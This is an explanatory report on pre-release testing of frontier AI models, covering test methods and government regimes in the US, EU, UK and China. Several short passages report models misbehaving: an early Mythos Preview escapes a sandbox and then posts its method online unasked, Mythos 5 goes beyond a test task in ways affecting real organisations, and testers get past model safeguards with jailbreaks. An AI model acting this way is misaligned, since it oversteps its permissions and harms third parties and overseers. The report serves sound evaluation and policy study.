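# International standards for pre-release testing of frontier AI models

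## What is pre-release testing of a frontier AI model?

Pre-release testing is the evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. Many official documents call it "pre-deployment testing". The debate over it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. Developers test these models in-house and often have outsiders test them too, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to run their own tests. There is no common set of tests that every frontier model must pass. Governments, standards bodies and developers are debating whether there should be one, what it should contain and who should run it.

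### Models, snapshots and releases

New models keep surpassing older ones, so a list of frontier models goes out of date within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent its first year on systems it thought likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capabilities. This is more a rule of thumb than a definition, but most testers use something similar.

An evaluation consists of tasks for the model, conditions under which it attempts them, and a rule for scoring what it does. Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, which developers call snapshots or checkpoints, and a tester may receive an earlier version than the one released to customers. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and so show more clearly what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

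The term "release" also needs defining, because a developer may use a model internally before offering it to anyone outside. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the US company's tests of that model, staff began widespread use of an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and even then offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. For the six weeks in between, the model was in internal deployment, meaning that it was in use inside the company but not released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour came to light only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review had ended. A test timed to the release date would have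 come too late to prevent that behaviour. Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download, pose a further problem because nobody can recall the copies.

### What testers look for

Pre-release testing focuses mostly on dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. Methods differ a good deal between these fields. For biology, Anthropic had experts probe its Mythos Preview model and ran "uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task such as writing a virology protocol. Cyber tests are easier to automate because a program can check whether a break-in worked.

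Tests of autonomy assess, among other things, whether a model could do the work of AI researchers. One outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model found four of them, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to match Mythos Preview's progress. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the model fell short of its capability threshold for automated research (a level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards or decisions). It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and based it mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model and secondarily on formal tests.

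A dangerous capability matters less if the model reliably refuses to use it for a criminal, so testers also attack the safeguards. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, found that the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

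Pre-release tests also examine a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. AISI tested whether pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research they were given in a simulated AI company. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Alignment is difficult to test because a model that recognises it may be under test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently as a result.

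### One government test from start to finish

AISI's cyber evaluation of Mythos Preview is one of the best documented government tests. Anthropic gave a pre-release version of the model to several outside groups, including government organisations. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026, soon after Anthropic's announcement.

AISI used two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI has these challenges at four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

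Such challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack strings dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

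These scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do. AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt on the ranges. Performance was still rising at that limit. In other work, AISI found that models solved around 8% of its cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. A tester who stops at one million tokens will report a score that is accurate for that limit but understates the danger.

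In other respects, the test was easier than a real attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

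AISI reported the results publicly in a post. Anthropic's system card includes closely matching findings from an unnamed tester, and Anthropic used outside results in its overall risk assessment. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI generally uses its findings to help developers strengthen safeguards, and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies.

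The evaluation had no pass mark, and AISI neither cleared the model nor blocked it. Anthropic decided to restrict access, citing mainly the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and noted that its safety policy had not required the restriction. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported different results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Anyone relying on a pre-release test therefore needs to know which version was tested.

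Testing carries its own risks. In a later evaluation, AISI gave a successor model, Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that let it resume most of its work around the start of October, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring.

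### A test, a standard, a pledge and a law

People often run these four together. An invented model, Larch, helps to keep them apart.

The developer of Larch, an AI model, gives a government institute access to it two weeks before launch. The institute has Larch attempt a simulated network attack ten times, and it completes the attack four times. This pre-release test shows how Larch performed under those conditions. The result counts as a pass or a fail only once someone decides how many completed attacks are too many.

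If a second country's institute runs its own simulation with a tenth of the token budget and gets one success in ten, nobody can tell whether the two results reflect the same ability. A technical standard addresses this problem. It is a document, agreed by a recognised body, on how to do or measure something. In this case it would specify how many attempts Larch gets, with what budget and tools, which version is used, and what the testers must report. A standard is binding only if a law or a contract refers to it, and it need not cover whether Larch should go on sale.

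The institutes had access to Larch because its maker had voluntarily pledged to share it, and the maker can withdraw that pledge. AISI also relies on voluntary pledges. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Pledges also vary in content. The best known is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more have since joined. METR, a research non-profit that itself tests models, tracks these commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and counted twelve companies with published safety policies at the end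 of 2025. A company can publish such a policy without giving any government a model to test.

Larch's score would decide whether the model can be released only if a law set a threshold, for example by forbidding release if the model completes the standard attack in more than two attempts out of ten. Such a law would also need a testing standard, because without one the maker would dispute every number. A duty to assess risk is much weaker. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call on developers to assess the risks of their models, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that all three leave the method largely undefined.

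### From Bletchley to a network of institutes

Government testing began with the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. At the summit, several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The UK founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), later renamed the AI Security Institute, the same month, and by February 2024 it had begun testing unreleased systems. AISI's archive records that it agreed with the new US institute in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and that the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that November and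 December.

In November 2024 these two bodies and their counterparts formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. By February 2026, when it published AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the removal of "Safety" from the name to a turn towards rigorous and comparable measurement methods. The American member also changed its name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to it as the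 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What a common standard is supposed to add

The most modest aim of a common standard is to make results comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which accompanied the network's first guidance document, gives this as a main reason for agreeing on methods. Results are hard to compare even for Mythos Preview, which is well documented. AISI estimated that its network attack would take a human 20 hours, while Anthropic's system card says that what appears to be the same exercise would take an expert "over 10 hours". But to keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits one set of its cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, and it acknowledges that this understates what current models can do. Whoever writes a common standard will have to choose between a measure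 that stays the same and one that shows a model's full ability, or pay for both.

A second hope is to avoid duplicate testing. If each of the network's ten members wanted weeks to test every new model itself, developers would face ten rounds of tests, and the institutes would use scarce experts to answer questions that others had already answered. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's results in place of its own. The joint British and American evaluations are a small version of this. Such arrangements are unlikely to end duplication altogether, because governments have reasons to run their own tests. AISI has argued that state testers can bring national security expertise and information that other testers lack.

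The third argument is about competition between countries. A model released in one country can be in use in most others the same day, so if one government tests strictly and its neighbour hardly tests at all, a developer gains by launching from the neighbour. Common rules would remove that gain. This is the strongest of the three arguments, and the one that a technical standard alone does least to address. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse it without moving to a laxer country. The argument therefore supports common legal requirements, or at least pledges that companies keep, based on a shared standard.

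Any such standard would also need frequent revision. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks in that set on every attempt, within the 2.5 million-token cap. Each task was estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI is now building harder tasks.

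## Who tests frontier models before release now, and under what rules?

An international standard would have to be added to existing arrangements, which differ in much more than test methods. American and British government bodies test the models that developers agree to share. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most capable models themselves and report to a regulator. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, but the assessment mostly covers the text the chatbot produces rather than what a hacker could do with it.

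### American testing by agreement

CAISI, the US testing centre, tests models under written agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. These give the centre access to major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing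 in classified settings.

Meta still had no agreement on 24 June, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models. The 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. CAISI published some results anyway. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. However, the centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month.

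The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political officials could mute or alter the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it more money and influence.

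The centre's mandate may be more awkward for other governments than its budget. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page under CAISI's new name, lists tasks for the centre that include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The body with the most access to American models therefore has instructions to resist some of what an international standard might contain.

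### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that added a second channel for testing, led by intelligence and security agencies. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

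A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and the government choose together. One day of access would be enough, and the period ends when the partners get the model, not when the public does. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or any other compulsory clearance.

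The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was complete. The scheme is voluntary and assesses offensive cyber capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration withheld the document, the testing metrics and the date on which companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

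Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them, but it is harder to see why the procedure and the criteria for trusted partners must also be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The secrecy is also an obstacle to an international standard, because other countries cannot align their tests with a benchmark they are not allowed to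 read.

### A voluntary system with an off switch

The order disclaims any power to license models, yet ten days after it was signed, government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter against the reported technique.

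According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department probably relied on export control law, and its order was the first use of such controls to restrict access to an AI model. These rules let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. But it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which weaker public models could find too. The government's own testers, at CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong, which would mean that the case for the shutdown didn't come from them.

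OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came next. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got it at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the limits as a response to a request, whereas *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". Both descriptions are defensible, because no one has identified any legal force behind the request, but it came while a competitor's two best models were offline by government order.

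In practice, the US government can stop a release, but there is no published test that a developer could pass or fail. In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed another pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. ABC News reported that as of November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.

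### California, New York and Illinois

Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, defined roughly as the risk of contributing to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

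The law doesn't prescribe any test. A developer chooses its own methods and thresholds, then must describe them truthfully and follow them or pay up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may become outdated. The approach also gives government bodies the means to check companies' claims, but the report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that, the state will have little ability to verify what developers disclose.

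New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

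Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has stronger verification requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A yearly audit can catch a company that skips its own tests, but it is too infrequent to check each model before launch, given that Anthropic released Mythos Preview and its successor two months apart.

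### European Union: the developer tests, the Commission supervises

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation particularly before the model first goes on the market, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it.

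In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that turns these general duties into steps. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign must prove by other means that it meets the law. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept, evaluates the model against that level, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

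The signatory puts the results in a Model Report and sends it to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one, so European officials may see the complete evidence only after the launch, when millions of people may already be using the model. The public sees at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

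For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this with fines, because under the Act's timetable its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, where these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate a model itself. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require official approval before release, but the Commission's strong powers over models already on sale give a developer that expects a recall reason to test properly beforehand.

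### United Kingdom: much expertise, no powers

AISI has published more about its pre-release tests than any other government body, but it depends entirely on developers' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic broke no rule when it refused to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined what would be needed to change that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access before release, or that any action will follow if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

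The committee identifies ten gaps in the British framework. The UK has no definition of acceptable risk and no statutory power to obtain a model. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, and there is no independent check on their safety claims. Nobody in government can restrict or halt a deployment, and releases that cannot be undone, such as those of open-weight models, have no special safeguards. Controls on internal use, training and containment are insufficient, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The committee also finds the rules on liability and whistleblower protection too weak.

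These gaps depend on one another. If AISI gained a right of access, it could measure a model's abilities, but without a definition of acceptable risk it couldn't tell a minister whether the result was bad enough to act on, and the minister couldn't act anyway. The committee recommends targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, which it wants the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. But the government decides whether to legislate. Even if it does, the committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Parliament could therefore set conditions only for offering those models in Britain.

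### China: a compulsory gate for a different danger

China has the clearest rule about release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any general chatbot open to the public. The measures exempt research, internal use and services not offered to the public in China.

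China's assessment has numerical pass marks, which no Western scheme has. Guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, since turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to subvert state power as well as violent and obscene material. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in services that need to be dependable. The provider, or a firm it hires, prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit is meant to stop developers from passing with a model that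 refuses everything.

Officials then run their own checks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they ask companies' models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still be very good at hacking. The tests grade its answers and include nothing like AISI's 32-step network attack or an uplift trial in biology. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is only guidance, and registration does not require passing a test for those risks.

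### One model in four jurisdictions

The table shows the arrangements as of December 2026, except for the New York and Illinois laws, which it shows as they will apply from January 2027.

| Who tests | Compulsory? | Before release? | Can anyone stop the release? | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal:** CAISI, and the NSA for cyber capability | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No licensing power, but the government used export controls in June 2026, after release | Rarely since June 2026; the cyber benchmark is classified |
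| **California:** the developer, by its own methods | Yes, to assess and report; no set test | Report due by the day of release | No; fines for violations | Yes, the developer's summaries |
| **New York and Illinois:** the developer; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, but no set test | Audits are yearly, not tied to a release | No approval step | Frameworks, yes |
| **EU:** the developer, with outside evaluators under the code | Yes | Yes, though the full report can follow the launch | No approval step; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Summaries at most |
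| **UK:** AISI | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | Often, at AISI's discretion |
| **China:** the developer or a hired firm, then the regulator | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes, by refusing registration | No, only the names of registered services |

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier, plans to launch it as a chatbot in the United States, the EU, the UK and China on the same day in spring 2027. The company has revenue above $500 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the case fits a large Chinese developer such as Alibaba better than an American one.

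The first deadline is the EU's, and it can fall during training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Larch will pass 10^25 operations. China's rules probably determine the launch date, because the company has to build its question banks, run the assessment and wait for registration. Meanwhile, it must evaluate Larch for the EU and write up the results in one form for the AI Office and another for California's public report. Its published framework has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois. The company has no obligations to CAISI, the NSA or AISI before launch.

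If the company does only what the law requires, Larch will reach the public without any government having tested whether it can break into a network or help make a pathogen. Chinese officials will have checked its answers for forbidden content. The EU and the American states will have the developer's own documents about the model, perhaps with an outside evaluator's findings. This is the largest gap in the table, and it exists even though three of the four jurisdictions have binding rules.

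A company that cooperates with everyone has the opposite problem of duplicated testing. It tests Larch's cyber abilities itself, an outside evaluator tests them for the European code, and CAISI, the NSA and AISI may each test them again. These testers may use different snapshots and token budgets, the NSA's benchmark is secret, and there is no mutual recognition of results. Biology is tested less because the NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so US government testing of biology depends on CAISI's agreement with the company.

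Some of the paperwork would be easy to merge. California, New York and the EU all ask how a developer assesses catastrophic or systemic risk, and one well-written framework could probably satisfy all three. Incident reporting rules differ more. If an agent running on Larch breaks into an outside company's systems, the developer has 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and the UK doesn't require a report. California's SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, which is a small precedent for joining these systems.

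If the company publishes Larch's weights, it matters much more whether testing comes before or after release, because Western governments' powers so far apply mainly after release. A recall order from the Commission or a letter from the Commerce Department would come too late to prevent people from copying the weights.

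## What have governments proposed internationally?

Between 21 September and 30 November 2026, governments put forward three international texts on frontier AI. Finland and Norway led "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which more than 20 countries have joined. On 9 November France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration, which both governments and companies signed. The British prime minister then proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

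All three favour independent checks on frontier models, but none is a treaty. None would require a developer to hand over a model before release, and none specifies what happens if a model does badly in a test. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, yet neither the United States nor China has joined the Call or the declaration.

### The September Call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text, about a page long, cites recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems, and makes demands of companies, governments and UN members.

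The signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a legislature can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company, and the signatories don't promise to pass any law. On a literal reading, a developer complies by writing into its own protocol that it will test every model. Most readers would still take the text as a call for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) did in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The lack of a promise to legislate changes little for the EU countries among the signatories, because the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. For signatories without such a law, a promise to pass one would have been the most valuable part of the text.

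The Call also does not define "deployment". Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a developer could argue that a test at the end of such a period is still "pre-deployment".

Governments and regional organisations face demands to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

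Finally, the Call says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" with the power to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is the only consequence in the Call for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The institution would not necessarily test models itself, and it would have no stated power to delay a release. The Call sets no deadline for this exploration and leaves the institution's design open.

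Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because the list stayed open. At the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, listed 22 leaders from 20 countries. Leaders outnumbered countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries and the Commission. By 25 September, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) listed 26 countries, still without the United States or China.

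The launch list extends beyond rich Western states. It includes Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, along with Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The UK, Japan, South Korea, India and France are missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. Only half of the ten members of NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, were represented. Neither the British nor the American government, the two with the most experience of testing unreleased models, was represented.

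In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but objected that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions. The criticism is fair, because the Call asks others to act but contains no commitments by its own signatories.

### The Paris declaration: who signed which version

President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November was meant to be more practical. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that eight countries were represented.

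The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, contains the newest official list of signatories. It names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

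The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, lists six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It lists ten companies because it includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits without explanation. It also names four civil-society signatories: LawZero (the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Press reports of six countries and ten companies match this earlier list.

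The wording also differs slightly. The French government's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification". The word adds little force to the text, since the commitments that follow create no means of verification beyond third-party evaluation.

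Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did any Chinese developer (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany and the European Commission had both backed the September Call but did not sign this one.

### What the Paris signatories promised

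The verb in each passage of the declaration determines how binding that passage is. The signatories "commit" to some things and "agree" to others, but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" the rest.

They commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", which common technical standards and evaluation methods would support. The priorities are misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. This list is close to what the best testers already cover, and much broader than the American government's classified cyber benchmark. The declaration names NAAIMES as a body that can help make results comparable, but doesn't assign the work of writing the framework to it or anyone else, and sets no deadline.

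The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. This is the most practical idea in the text. If AISI and Anthropic had both reported their time estimates for the 32-step network attack in one format, with the assumptions behind them, readers might know why the two estimates differ so much. But whoever ran the test decides what is sensitive, and is most likely to withhold alarming results, such as a model's success in designing a pathogen. The repository could therefore make frontier models look safer than they are.

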